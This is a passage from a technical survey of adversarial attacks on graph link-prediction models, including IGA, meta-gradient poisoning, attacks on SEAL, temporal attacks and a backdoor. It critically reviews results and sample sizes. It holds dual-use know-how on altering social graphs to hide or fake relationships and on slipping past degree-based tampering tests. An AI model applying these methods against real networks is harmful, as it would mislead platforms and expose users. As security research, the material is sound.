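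A successful attack therefore usually changed about half as many edges as the target nodes had. This doesn't clearly meet Chen and colleagues' own standard for going unnoticed, and in a social network, a friend of either target would probably notice the changes.

### Why the changes transfer so well

The same altered graphs were much more effective against other predictors. The table gives the success rates on two of the networks. "One endpoint" refers to the restricted version of IGA.

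| Predictor | Co-authors: any edge | Co-authors: one endpoint | Co-authors: DICE | Facebook: any edge | Facebook: one endpoint | Facebook: DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 56% | 24% | 2% | 53% | 23% | 0.3% |
| DeepWalk | 77% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| node2vec | 71% | 96% | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common neighbours | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Resource allocation | 96% | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
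| Katz | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 81% |

The results for DICE suggest that, with a budget this large, most predictors are easy to fool by changing edges near the target, so an attack's success across predictors need not reflect something universal about the graph in the autoencoder's gradients. DICE uses no gradients and almost never fooled the autoencoder, but it succeeded on at least 81% of Facebook targets against every other predictor in the table. Against DeepWalk, it needed slightly fewer changes than IGA, 93 compared with 99. The gradients add more on the sparse co-authorship network, where DICE fooled DeepWalk only half the time.

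The autoencoder was the hardest model to fool, even though it was the only one the attacker had full access to. Sun and colleagues also found it the most resistant when they attacked DeepWalk and LINE.

The restricted attack sometimes transferred better than the unrestricted one. On the co-authorship network, it fooled DeepWalk on every target and changed 2.7 edges on average, compared with 5.7 for the unrestricted attack. This is probably because the unrestricted attack can use part of its budget on edges that matter only because of the autoencoder's particular weights. The restricted attack must make every change at one target node, and changes there are enough to remove a pair's common neighbours. DeepWalk trains a node's vector on the walks that pass through it, so replacing much of a node's neighbourhood moves its vector a long way.

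The number of changes needed on Facebook fits this explanation. The restricted attack needed fewer changes against common neighbours (46 compared with 50) and resource allocation (35 compared with 41). It needed more (22 compared with 16) against an index based on short random walks, which depends on edges further away.

The comparison may also rest on small samples of different sizes. On the co-authorship network, the success rates against the autoencoder all correspond to whole numbers out of 274 pairs. The rates for DeepWalk on the yeast network look like 25 out of 26 for the unrestricted attack, 23 out of 25 for the restricted one and 23 out of 30 for DICE. If so, a difference of a few percentage points between two attacks means very little.

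### Later figures and a general-purpose rival

*Link Prediction Adversarial Attack Via Iterative Gradient Attack* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the paper, presents IGA as both a way to protect privacy and a test of robustness. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported slightly different results for IGA in the GraphAttacker paper from those of 2018. The success rate against the autoencoder on Facebook is 55.84% instead of 52.84%, and against DeepWalk it is 97.66% instead of 100%. The average numbers of changed edges are identical, as are the success rates against the autoencoder on the other two networks. The differences do not affect the conclusions.

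GraphAttacker uses one system to attack both nodes and links, so it is a better test of whether links need their own attack. Its success rate on links was almost the same as IGA's, at 57% compared with 56% on Facebook and 69% compared with 70% on yeast. However, it changed 211 edges per target on Facebook, compared with 135 for IGA, and 21 compared with 8 on the co-authorship network. A general attack can therefore succeed about as often as a specialised one, but it needs to change far more edges. When Chen and colleagues also required GraphAttacker to preserve the degree distribution, its success rate on Facebook links fell to 49%.

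Links were much harder to attack than nodes. On Cora, GraphAttacker made a GCN misclassify 98% of target nodes with about 6 changes each, but flipped the autoencoder's predictions for only 65% of target links, with about 54 changes each. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because flipping a link prediction usually takes a large change in the predicted probability.

GraphAttacker worked best against target nodes when it changed only the target's own edges, but against target links it usually did better when it could change any edge nearby. The paper speculates that adding edges at a link's two endpoints may not be enough to cancel the influence of the existing links around them.

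### Poisoning a variational autoencoder

IGA is an evasion attack, so it may stop working if the owner retrains the model on the altered graph. Li and colleagues accounted for this retraining in their 2025 attack.

Their target was the variational graph autoencoder, which Kipf and Welling introduced alongside the ordinary one. Instead of a single embedding, it calculates a probability distribution for each node and draws the embedding from it. Training maximises

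E[log p(A | Z)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z))

The first term rewards embeddings Z that reproduce the graph. The second is a penalty that grows as the learned distribution q moves away from a fixed, simple distribution p.

The attack is again a bi-level problem. The attacker looks for an altered graph Â that maximises the target loss L_t(Â, θ\*), where θ\* are the weights that training on Â would produce. Sun and colleagues handled the inner level with a condition that holds once training has finished. Li and colleagues follow the training steps themselves. Simplified to plain gradient descent, each step updates the weights by

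θ_{i+1} = θ_i − η ∂L/∂θ_i

where L is the ordinary training loss and η is the step size. Since L depends on the graph, so does every later θ. The attack adds up the target loss over all training steps and differentiates the sum:

d/dA Σ_i L_t(A, θ_i) = Σ_i [ ∂L_t/∂A + (∂L_t/∂θ_i)(dθ_i/dA) ]

The first term in the brackets is the kind of gradient that IGA uses. The second measures how an edge affects the target by changing what the model learns. The whole expression is called a meta-gradient.

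Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a number a at each step, where a depends on the graph. The weight is a/2 after one step and 3a/4 after two. An edge that raises a by 0.1 therefore raises the weight by 0.05 after one step and by 0.075 after two. IGA would miss this effect because it treats the weight as fixed.

The attacker in this scenario knows the graph and the node features but not the model's details, so they train their own variational autoencoder as a surrogate. After calculating the meta-gradient, they choose edges by the same rule as IGA until the budget runs out.

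Unlike IGA, the attack calculates the gradient only once and uses it for all its changes. Given how much IGA gained from recalculating, this probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The sum also gives the early training steps as much weight as the last ones, although the owner uses only the final model.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on three citation networks with budgets of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of all edges. They retrained the model on each altered graph. The table shows the range of success rates across networks and budgets.

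| Attack | Hiding a link | Promoting a link |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| IGA | 25–35% | 45–60% |
| DICE | 30–40% | 50–65% |
| Meta-learning attack designed for node classifiers | 35–45% | 60–70% |
| Li and colleagues | 40–50% | 90–100% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so a difference of 5 percentage points amounts to a single pair. The advantage in hiding links is therefore uncertain, but the advantage in promoting them is much larger and appears in all nine combinations of network and budget.

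IGA did worse than DICE here in most cases, although DICE almost never fooled the autoencoder in Chen and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that IGA chooses its changes for one set of weights, which retraining replaces.

The budgets are also much larger than they seem, because they are set as a share of all edges in the graph but used to attack a single pair. On Cora, 1% of edges is 54 changes, which greatly exceeds the link degree, since two typical papers together have about eight citations. On PubMed, the largest of the three networks, 1% is 443 changes.

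The paper's tables and most of its discussion show that promoting links succeeded more often than hiding them, although one sentence says the opposite. The attack mostly adds edges. With a 5% budget, the number of edges in Cora rose from 4,488 to 4,656, and the average distance between two nodes fell from 6.8 steps to 6.4.

The training loss may also make promotion easier. Its weight w makes the few present edges count as much in total as the many absent ones, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score every pair 0.5. An absent link may therefore start close to the threshold.

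### When the target is a number

Other researchers kept IGA's procedure but changed what it attacks. In *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to attack link prediction in networks that change over time. *IGA-LWP*, published in January 2026, attacks models that predict the strength of a link, such as the number of messages between two students.

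The target is now a number, so there is no prediction to flip. The attack first rescales each weight w to e^(−1/w), which lies between 0 and 1. A link with one message becomes 0.37 and a link with two becomes 0.61. The loss on the target pair is then the squared error:

L_t = (w_t − w′_t)²

where w_t is the true weight and w′_t is the prediction. The surrogate is an autoencoder that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour.

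IGA-LWP changes only the weights of existing links, so it rarely needs IGA's skipping rule. For example, IGA would have to skip an existing edge with a gradient of +0.9, but IGA-LWP can increase its weight. The budget limits the number of changes to half the sum of the two nodes' degrees, and a separate setting controls their size.

The gradient of the squared error is −2(w_t − w′_t) times the gradient of the prediction, so the attack pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong. The paper doesn't discuss this. If the true weight is 0.60 and the model predicts 0.65, the attack initially pushes the prediction up. An attacker who wanted to make a close relationship look weak would instead have to minimise w′_t directly, just as an attacker who wants to hide an ordinary link minimises the dot product.

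The experiments used four networks, with ten target links per run, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table shows the root mean squared prediction error and the correlation between predicted and true weights. In the one-endpoint version, the attacker can change only links at one of the two target nodes.

| Network | Error: original | Error: any link | Error: one endpoint | Correlation: original | Correlation: any link | Correlation: one endpoint |
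|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 0.190 | 0.321 | 0.301 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Worm metabolism | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Co-authors | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 0.187 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.52 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

Random changes anywhere in the network had almost no effect. Restricting the attack to one endpoint weakened it much less than in the original IGA tests, where the restriction cut the success rate by more than half. This may be partly because the success rate counts an attack slightly too weak to flip a link as a complete failure, while the same attack still increases the error of a predicted weight.

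On the co-authorship network, the restricted attack did slightly better than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes, so following the largest gradient one step at a time doesn't always find the best combination of changes.

### The memory cost of a gradient for every pair

IGA needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, linked or not, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The Facebook graph has about 16 million matrix entries, which take up 65 megabytes at four bytes each. PubMed, with 19,717 papers, has 389 million entries, or 1.6 gigabytes. The calculation has to keep several matrices of this size in memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for an attack on PubMed at around 20 gigabytes, more than the 12 gigabytes on Chen and colleagues' graphics card. A single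 matrix for VK's 194 million users would take up about 150 million gigabytes.

Storing only the existing edges would solve the memory problem, but the attacker would then have no gradients for absent edges and could only delete edges, not add them. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, point out this limitation in an earlier gradient attack by Dai and colleagues. The limitation doesn't affect IGA-LWP, which only changes existing links.

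An attack on a single target pair doesn't need most of the full gradient matrix. In a two-layer autoencoder, if two nodes are each more than two steps from either target, an edge between them has no effect on the score, so its gradient is zero. A direct attack needs only two rows of the matrix, which would take up about 1.6 gigabytes even for VK. The autoencoder would still have to process the rest of the graph.

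SGA, a method by Li, Xie and colleagues, attacks single nodes. It extracts the part of the graph within a few steps of the target and calculates gradients only there, using a surrogate model without ReLU. In a direct attack on PubMed, it was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack. GraphAttacker does the same for links, using the neighbourhoods of both endpoints. On the yeast and Facebook networks, it has to stop one step from the target because going two steps would include thousands of nodes.

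A small neighbourhood can exclude the best edges to add, since these may lead to distant parts of the graph. GraphAttacker therefore adds random nodes from outside the neighbourhood. In its tests on Cora's nodes, leaving out these random nodes reduced the success rate from 98% to 65%.

Geisler and colleagues developed a method that can consider edges anywhere in the graph. It keeps a random block of possible edge flips in memory and assigns each flip a probability. After each gradient step, it lowers the probabilities if necessary so that they add up to no more than the budget. Suppose four flips have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and the budget is one flip. Subtracting about 0.27 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 and 0. The method then replaces the flip at 0 with a new random one and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds, it stops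 replacing flips, adjusts the remaining probabilities, and uses them to draw the final flips at random.

The memory needed for the flips depends on the block size, not the number of possible edges. Geisler and colleagues used a model designed for large graphs to attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes. They also attacked all nodes at once in a graph of 2.5 million. The block normally has to be larger than the budget, although *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) notes that a greedy version of the method avoids this. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the approach to financial networks, where two accounts can have many transactions between them.

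A random block can still miss good edges, as Bojchevski and Günnemann's sample of 20,000 additions may have. *EvA* (2025) compared the block method with a gradient-free evolutionary search on a large citation network. The block method still performed far worse when the block was increased from 3 million flips to 10 million, and larger blocks didn't fit in memory.

Geisler and colleagues tested their method on node classification, but it should work for node pairs if the attacker replaces the loss. IGA's loss is suitable for one pair. With many pairs, it puts weight on targets that are already misclassified, a flaw that Geisler and colleagues identified in attacks on many nodes. When the attacker is hiding links, the slope of −ln s with respect to the dot product has size 1 − s. A pair with a score of 0.01, which is already well hidden, gets a weight of 0.99, while a pair at 0.6, which still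 needs hiding, gets only 0.4. Geisler and colleagues' alternative losses concentrate on targets close to the decision boundary and could double the strength of the attack on common datasets.

Poisoning needs even more memory, because computing a meta-gradient requires storing every training step it differentiates through. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) suggests either using only a few training steps or finding the changes with an evasion attack and reusing them for poisoning. The second option needs less memory, but IGA's weak results against retrained models suggest that this option could be much less effective for link prediction.

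## Attacks on predictors that read the subgraph around a pair (2020)

A graph autoencoder computes one embedding per node and uses it for every pair that includes the node. Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks*, introduced SEAL, a predictor that instead extracts the subgraph around each pair and uses it to classify the pair as linked or not linked. SEAL can therefore represent the same node quite differently in two pairs, which makes it a good test of whether attacks on pairs need their own methods.

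### How SEAL classifies a pair

SEAL first extracts an enclosing subgraph, which contains every node within h steps of either target node and all the edges among those nodes. It then gives each node a label based on its distances d_x and d_y from the two targets, x and y:

label = 1 + min(d_x, d_y) + ⌊d/2⌋ × (⌊d/2⌋ + (d mod 2) − 1), where d = d_x + d_y

⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down, and d mod 2 is 1 if d is odd and 0 if it is even. Both targets get the label 1. A shared neighbour gets 2, a node one step from one target and two from the other gets 3, and a node that can't reach one of the targets gets 0. SEAL removes one target when it measures the distance to the other, so that no path can run through the removed target (*Sampling Enclosing Subgraphs for Link Prediction*, 2022).

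Finally, a graph neural network combines the labelled nodes into one vector for the whole subgraph and outputs a probability for each answer. The network can also use node attributes and embeddings. During training, SEAL removes any edge between the two targets, since that edge would reveal the answer.

The labels help SEAL distinguish pairs that can look identical when each person is embedded separately. In the line of four friends, Ana and Dan are mirror images, so an autoencoder with no features to tell people apart gives them the same embedding. It must then give Ben and Dan the same score as Ben and Ana, although only Ana is Ben's friend. SEAL can tell the pairs apart because Ben and Dan share a neighbour, Cleo, while Ben and Ana share none. *Labeling Trick* (2020) attributes SEAL's advantage over graph autoencoders to these labels.

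SEAL's advantage can be large. On a network of internet routers without node attributes, Zhang and Chen measured an AUC of 0.96 for SEAL, 0.62 for the variational autoencoder and 0.56 for common neighbours. The scores were closer on USAir, a network of airline routes, with 0.97 for SEAL, 0.89 for the autoencoder and 0.94 for common neighbours.

### Why a small subgraph may be enough

Zhang and Chen justify the small subgraph with a theory of decaying heuristics. These are similarity scores of the form

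H(x, y) = η Σ_l γ^l f(x, y, l)

where γ is between 0 and 1, η is a positive constant, and l runs over lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the Katz index, f is the number of walks of length l between x and y. In rooted PageRank, it is the probability that a random walker from x is at y after l steps. SimRank also has this form, and there f is the probability that two walkers, one from each target, first meet after l steps.

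Any walk between x and y of at most 2h + 1 steps stays inside the enclosing subgraph. A node outside it is at least h + 1 steps from both targets, so a walk through that node would take at least 2h + 2 steps. The subgraph therefore contains everything needed to calculate the first 2h + 1 terms of Katz or PageRank. If f is at most λ^l for some λ below 1/γ, the missing terms add up to at most

η (γλ)^(2h+2) / (1 − γλ)

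For Katz, λ can be the highest degree in the graph. With γ = 0.0005 and a highest degree of 200, γλ is 0.1, so each extra hop makes the bound 100 times smaller.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the scores are tiny too. With h = 1, the bound is about 0.0001, while a single shared friend adds 0.00000025 to the Katz score. For PageRank with a typical γ of 0.85, the bound is still 0.38 at h = 2. Experiments provide better evidence for using small subgraphs. Zhang and Chen found that accuracy usually stopped improving by h = 3, so they used only h = 1 or 2.

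### What one edge flip changes

*Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) presents an evasion attack on SEAL. The attacker knows the whole graph and all the model's weights, but controls only a chosen set of nodes and can't flip the target edge itself. The attack maximises Nettack's margin, with the opposite of SEAL's original prediction as the only wrong class.

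Flipping an edge changes both the subgraph's adjacency matrix and its node labels, which are the two inputs to the neural network. Suppose Dan, at the end of the line of four friends, has another friend, Finn. The table shows the labels for the target pair Ana and Cleo with h = 2.

| Person | Original label | After Ana befriends Dan | After Ben and Cleo part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 |
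| Dan | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Finn | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Ana's new friendship changes Finn's label even though Finn's own friendships stay the same. A gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix alone would not include this effect, because it is computed with the labels held fixed. Flipping an edge can also add nodes to the subgraph or remove them.

Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary gradient methods don't apply, though they don't test how badly such methods would perform. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) later developed continuous approximations for attacking models that use distances between nodes as inputs. A similar approach might make gradients usable against SEAL.

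The labels also make it hard to reuse an attack designed for a single node. Dan's label depends on which pair SEAL is scoring, so an attacker has no single label to change. SEAL's task is closer to classifying a whole graph, except that SEAL has to extract the subgraph again after every change.

### Two greedy searches

The slower of the two algorithms, GGSP, tries individual edge flips and measures their actual effect. At each step, it

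1. lists the permitted flips that have one end within h − 1 steps of a target and the other end at a node the attacker controls;
2. extracts the subgraph again for each flip, recalculates the labels and runs SEAL;
3. makes the flip with the highest margin.

The attack stops when the prediction changes or the budget runs out. With h = 1, every candidate edge touches one of the targets, so the attack is entirely direct. With h = 2, the candidates also include edges at the targets' neighbours. USAir has 332 nodes and an average degree of about 13, so h = 2 gives roughly 9,000 candidates per step for a typical pair if the attacker controls every node.

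GGSP's search leaves out some flips that can change the subgraph, although Lin and colleagues say it doesn't. For example, an edge between two of Ana's friends lies inside her pair's one-hop subgraph, but the search doesn't include it. GGSP could therefore miss some useful flips.

The faster algorithm, OGSP, considers only flips meant to change the number of shared neighbours. To hide a link, it deletes edges where the two neighbourhoods overlap. To promote one, it connects a node near one target to the other target's side. It can also add two edges at once from a node outside the subgraph, one towards each target. For example, if Ana and Cleo had no friends in common, a stranger could befriend both.

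When h = 1 and the target edge is missing from the data, the pseudocode for hiding a link lists only edges between two shared neighbours. Deleting those edges would leave both neighbours shared. According to the paper's text, the aim is to reduce the number of shared neighbours, so the text is the better guide. OGSP took less time than GGSP and was about ten times faster on a network of worm neurons.

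### The degree-distribution test

Both algorithms reject flips that would noticeably change the distribution of degrees, using the test that Zügner and colleagues introduced with Nettack. In many networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), which is called a power law. The test estimates the exponent α from the n nodes with at least a minimum degree d_min:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(d_i / (d_min − ½))

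It makes this estimate for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both combined. It then calculates

Λ = 2 [ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(combined)]

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a power law fits the degrees. If two separate curves fit much better than one shared curve, Λ is large and the change is noticeable. The attack accepts a flip only if Λ is below 0.004.

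This threshold is much stricter than that of a standard test at the 5% level, which would accept values up to 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose a threshold that would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same power law. They reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate too often than miss an attack.

However, the fit depends only on the number of nodes and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Going from one friend to two changes that sum as much as going from 50 to 100. An attacker can also offset an added edge by deleting one elsewhere. The test doesn't check who is friends with whom, so it could accept a graph in which the two targets have lost most of their friends and gained new ones.

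Lin and colleagues define the limit relative to the original graph, but their pseudocode checks each flip only against the current graph. Many small shifts could each pass this check and still add up to a large one. They count an attack as successful only if the final graph meets the limit, so the search might make a series of permitted flips and still fail at the end.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that attackers can easily get around tests of this kind. Their attack generated four times as many candidate edges as it needed and chose those that changed the test score least. This lowered the scores of four tests by 64% to 100% but reduced the attack's effect on node classification by at most 2 percentage points. The scores stayed near zero until the attack had changed about 5% to 12% of the edges in Cora. Jo and colleagues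 used the ordinary 5% significance level, so the stricter threshold would catch some attacks earlier. But an attack on one pair usually changes a much smaller share of the graph.

### How often the attack worked

Lin and colleagues randomly chose 20 pairs that SEAL classified correctly, half of them links and half non-links, and averaged the results over five runs. The budget for each pair was its link degree. The table shows the success rates. The attacker controls every node in all columns but the last.

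| Network | Nodes | Edges | GGSP | OGSP | GGSP, a quarter of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAir | 332 | 2,126 | 96.3% | 98% | 66.3% |
| Co-authors | 1,589 | 2,742 | 100% | 79% | 97.5% |
| Worm neurons | 297 | 2,148 | 87.5% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 82.5% | 78% | 69.9% |

The samples are small. Five runs of 20 pairs would give 100 attempts, but 87.5% and 82.5% aren't whole numbers out of 100. All four GGSP rates in the first results column correspond to whole numbers out of 80, so the averages may come from only four runs. Either way, OGSP's lead on USAir is too small to mean much, though its shortfall on the co-authorship network is large enough to take seriously.

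A separate test on USAir used 359 pairs, with the attacker controlling a quarter of the nodes. The attack succeeded on 91% of pairs with a link degree below 30, 65% of those between 31 and 90, and 44% of those above 90. Well-connected pairs were harder to attack even though the attacker had a larger budget for them. One likely reason is that two hubs share many neighbours, and an attacker with a quarter of the nodes can remove only some of them.

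The attacker's budget was large throughout. Two random airports in USAir have about 26 edges in total, so the attacker could change about 1.2% of the network's edges to flip one prediction. For the best-connected pairs, the limit was more than 4%. By comparison, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for attacks with budgets of one to five changes. Lin and colleagues show a case where one added edge promoted a link between two co-authors, but they don't report how many edge changes a successful attack usually needed.

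Their experiments also lack a comparison with random or simple changes. This matters because DICE, which uses no information about the model, fooled most predictors in Chen and colleagues' tests with a budget of this size. The results show that SEAL is vulnerable but not how much the search contributes to the attack's success.

IGA succeeded on only 56% of targets when attacking an autoencoder on a similar co-authorship network with the same budget rule. GGSP's higher success rate against SEAL may come from its search rather than from SEAL being easier to fool, because GGSP measures the effect of each flip exactly, while IGA estimates it from a gradient. GGSP is practical only on small graphs, and the largest one here has 1,589 nodes.

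The attacker's powers are also unrealistic for a social network. The attack assumes that someone who controls a quarter of the accounts can add a friendship between any of them and a target, but on most such sites the target would have to accept.

### Why the changes transferred to most indices

Lin and colleagues tested transfer with the graphs that OGSP produced. The table shows the AUC of several predictors on three of the networks.

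| Predictor | USAir: original | USAir: attacked | Co-authors: original | Co-authors: attacked | Blogs: original | Blogs: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 0.967 | 0.002 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.940 | 0.277 |
| Common neighbours | 0.926 | 0.139 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.908 | 0.564 |
| Resource allocation | 0.947 | 0.246 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.400 |
| Katz | 0.910 | 0.780 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.919 | 0.590 |
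| Preferential attachment | 0.843 | 0.827 | 0.631 | 0.178 | 0.899 | 0.881 |
| Subgraph kernel | 0.960 | 0.517 | 0.982 | 0.467 | 0.929 | 0.500 |

An AUC near zero means that the ranking is reversed, but it doesn't mean that SEAL's accuracy collapsed across the whole network. SEAL classified all the target pairs correctly before the attack, so its original AUC on them would have been 1. The original AUCs in the table are lower, which suggests that they come from the full test set and the attacked scores only from the targets.

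The attack transfers to common neighbours and resource allocation because OGSP is designed to change the number of shared neighbours. Katz usually suffers too, since it gives the most weight to short walks, although it held up well on USAir. The subgraph kernel is the predictor most like SEAL, since it also learns from enclosing subgraphs, yet the attack only reduced it to roughly chance. This suggests that the attack exploits a reliance on shared neighbours more than any weakness particular to subgraph models.

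Preferential attachment scores a pair by multiplying the two nodes' degrees and ignores shared neighbours. Suppose two linked hub airports have 60 edges each and two unlinked small airports have 5 each, so the pairs score 3,600 and 25. If the attack removes ten edges from each hub and adds three to each small airport, the scores become 2,500 and 64, and the true link still ranks far higher. The co-authorship network is an exception because researchers have only about three co-authors on average, so a few changes to their degrees can reverse the order. The AUC there fell from 0.631 to 0.178.

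### Attacks on later pair-specific predictors

SEAL has many successors. *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* (2024) lists several, including WalkPool, which combines the nodes of the subgraph in a new way, and SUREL, which generates subgraphs more efficiently. *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (2021) describes a model that follows longer paths between the two nodes, so an attacker might have to search further from the pair. Researchers still use SEAL, and *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) combines it with a model for changing networks.

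No attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to be designed specifically for these predictors. The closest test is in *CORE* (Dong, Guo and Chawla, 2024), which used CLGA, a general poisoning attack that doesn't target particular pairs. ELPH and NCNC in the table below are newer models that, like SEAL, compute a representation for each pair. The scores are the percentage of true links ranked above the 50th-highest-ranked absent link, before and after the attack flipped a number of edges equal to 50% of the total.

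| Predictor | Worm neurons: original | Worm neurons: attacked | USAir: original | USAir: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 57.3 | 46.8 | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| SEAL | 67.3 | 51.0 | 91.8 | 81.5 |
| ELPH | 66.1 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| NCNC | 60.4 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the advanced predictors are more vulnerable because they are more sensitive to structure. SEAL's score fell more than the GCN's on both networks but was still higher after the attack, and NCNC's score on USAir didn't change. The attack was also far larger than a user could carry out unnoticed.

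Their own method, which prunes misleading edges before making a prediction, gives more direct evidence that pairs differ. It can treat the same edge differently for each target pair, and it did so for nearly half of the edges in the worm and router networks. An attack chosen for one pair may therefore not suit neighbouring pairs.

Predictors like SEAL have also been tested in chip design. To protect a circuit from copying, a designer can add switches controlled by a secret key, so that a copier can't tell which of two possible wires is real. *MuxLink* (2021) uses link prediction to choose between them, scoring the subgraph around each wire. According to *Similarity-Based Logic Locking Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2023), MuxLink can recover the key with close to 100% accuracy for different designs. *AutoLock* (2023) uses an evolutionary search to find circuits on which MuxLink does badly,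 and lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points in early tests. Like GGSP, AutoLock needs no gradients, but a circuit designer has much more freedom to change the graph than a member of a social network.

Recent attacks on link prediction have mostly targeted other models. In *LoReTTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) attacked four models for changing networks, none of which classifies the subgraph around a pair. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025) describes a backdoor, an attack that trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a planted pattern appears. For each target pair, the attacker adds a new node connected to both members and gives it features common among their neighbours. The paper presents the attack for models that score pairs from node embeddings. In SEAL, the new node would be a shared neighbour with the label 2, so the pattern might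 work there too.

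## Attacks on links that form over time (2019 to 2025)

Many predictors also use the order in which earlier links formed. Some take a series of snapshots, such as a monthly graph of who emailed whom. Others take a stream of events (u, v, t), each recording that u and v interacted at time t. Both predict links that form after the period their input covers.

When links form over time, the attacker can choose when to flip an edge as well as which edge to flip. With six monthly snapshots, each possible flip can be made in any of six months, and one that affects the prediction in June may make no difference in January. Timing also complicates the rule against flipping the target pair. The data doesn't contain the future link, but it does record past contact between the same two people, which is often the best evidence that they will be in touch again.

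### Gradients across snapshots

Chen and colleagues introduced the time-aware gradient attack in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2021. This white-box evasion attack hides one future link from a model called DDNE. To predict whether person i will contact person j, DDNE takes i's row of the adjacency matrix from each snapshot, which lists i's contacts in that period. A recurrent network processes these rows one at a time, in both directions, and carries a summary from each step to the next. Further layers then calculate p_ij, the probability of a link.

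The attacker differentiates the loss −(1 − p_ij)² with respect to i's row in every snapshot. The attack therefore changes only i's own links, like the single-node version of IGA. In each round, the attacker

1. picks the five links with the largest gradients in each snapshot;
2. flips each one separately and runs DDNE on the result;
3. keeps the flip that gives the lowest p_ij.

The attack runs the model to see whether a flip helps, so unlike IGA, it ignores the sign of the gradient. Suppose DDNE predicts a 0.70 probability that Ana and Cleo will be in touch in July. Deleting Ana's June contact with Ben lowers it to 0.55, deleting her April contact with him lowers it to 0.66, and adding a contact with Dan in May lowers it to 0.60. The attacker makes the June deletion and starts the next round.

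A slower version keeps every candidate from each round and chooses among them at the end. With two snapshots and ten rounds, it could have to compare 10 billion sequences. The search can stop early if it hides the target, but the paper doesn't explain how the search finished when it failed to do so.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six networks with a budget of ten changes. The table shows the success rates on the 100 links in each network to which DDNE assigned the highest probabilities. The common-neighbour rule adds and deletes links according to how many neighbours two people share.

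| Network | People | Common-neighbour rule | Fast Gradient Attack | Time-aware, greedy | Time-aware, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 151 | 32% | 86% | 95% | 97% |
| Democratic Party emails | 1,891 | 37% | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| Linux mailing list | 2,210 | 24% | 68% | 77% | 77% |
| Enron emails | 2,628 | 33% | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Serbian Wikipedia messages | 46,300 | 40% | 79% | 88% | 88% |
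| Flickr friendships | 74,927 | 19% | 64% | 72% | 72% |

Random changes hid at most 2% of these links. The greedy version beat the Fast Gradient Attack by 5 to 9 percentage points. The Fast Gradient Attack flips the link with the largest gradient, while the time-aware attack tries ten flips per round and measures their effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing snapshots and how much from trying more flips.

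Ten changes can be a lot for one person, since the average degree is about 2 on Flickr and about 1 in the Democratic Party emails. The people in the target links probably had more contacts than that. Even one change can cover a lot of activity in the Enron data, where each snapshot spans three months, so deleting a link erases three months of emails between two people.

In one example from the company emails, both versions lowered a link's probability from 0.81 to below 0.2 with seven changes. The greedy version mostly changed the recent snapshot, while the slower one tended to change the earlier snapshot and add links. An attacker may therefore have several good times to act. Chen and colleagues suggest that early changes attract less attention.

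The paper also tests an attack that only adds links, since dropping a contact is usually socially harder than making one. The text reports slightly less success, but the table's success rates and numbers of changes are identical to the slower version's in the main test, with two of the three target types swapped. This looks like a copying error, so it remains unclear how much success the attack loses without deletions.

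### Learning from the model's answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, assumed that the attacker sees only the model's predictions. The attacker tries to make the model commit as many errors as possible in predicting the next graph, rather than to hide one link. The target model, DyGCN, applies a GCN to each snapshot, feeds the results into a recurrent network, and predicts the whole next graph at once.

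The attack uses reinforcement learning, as RL-S2V did for node classification. It considers only the 30% of nodes with the most links and the 30% with the fewest, and works as follows:

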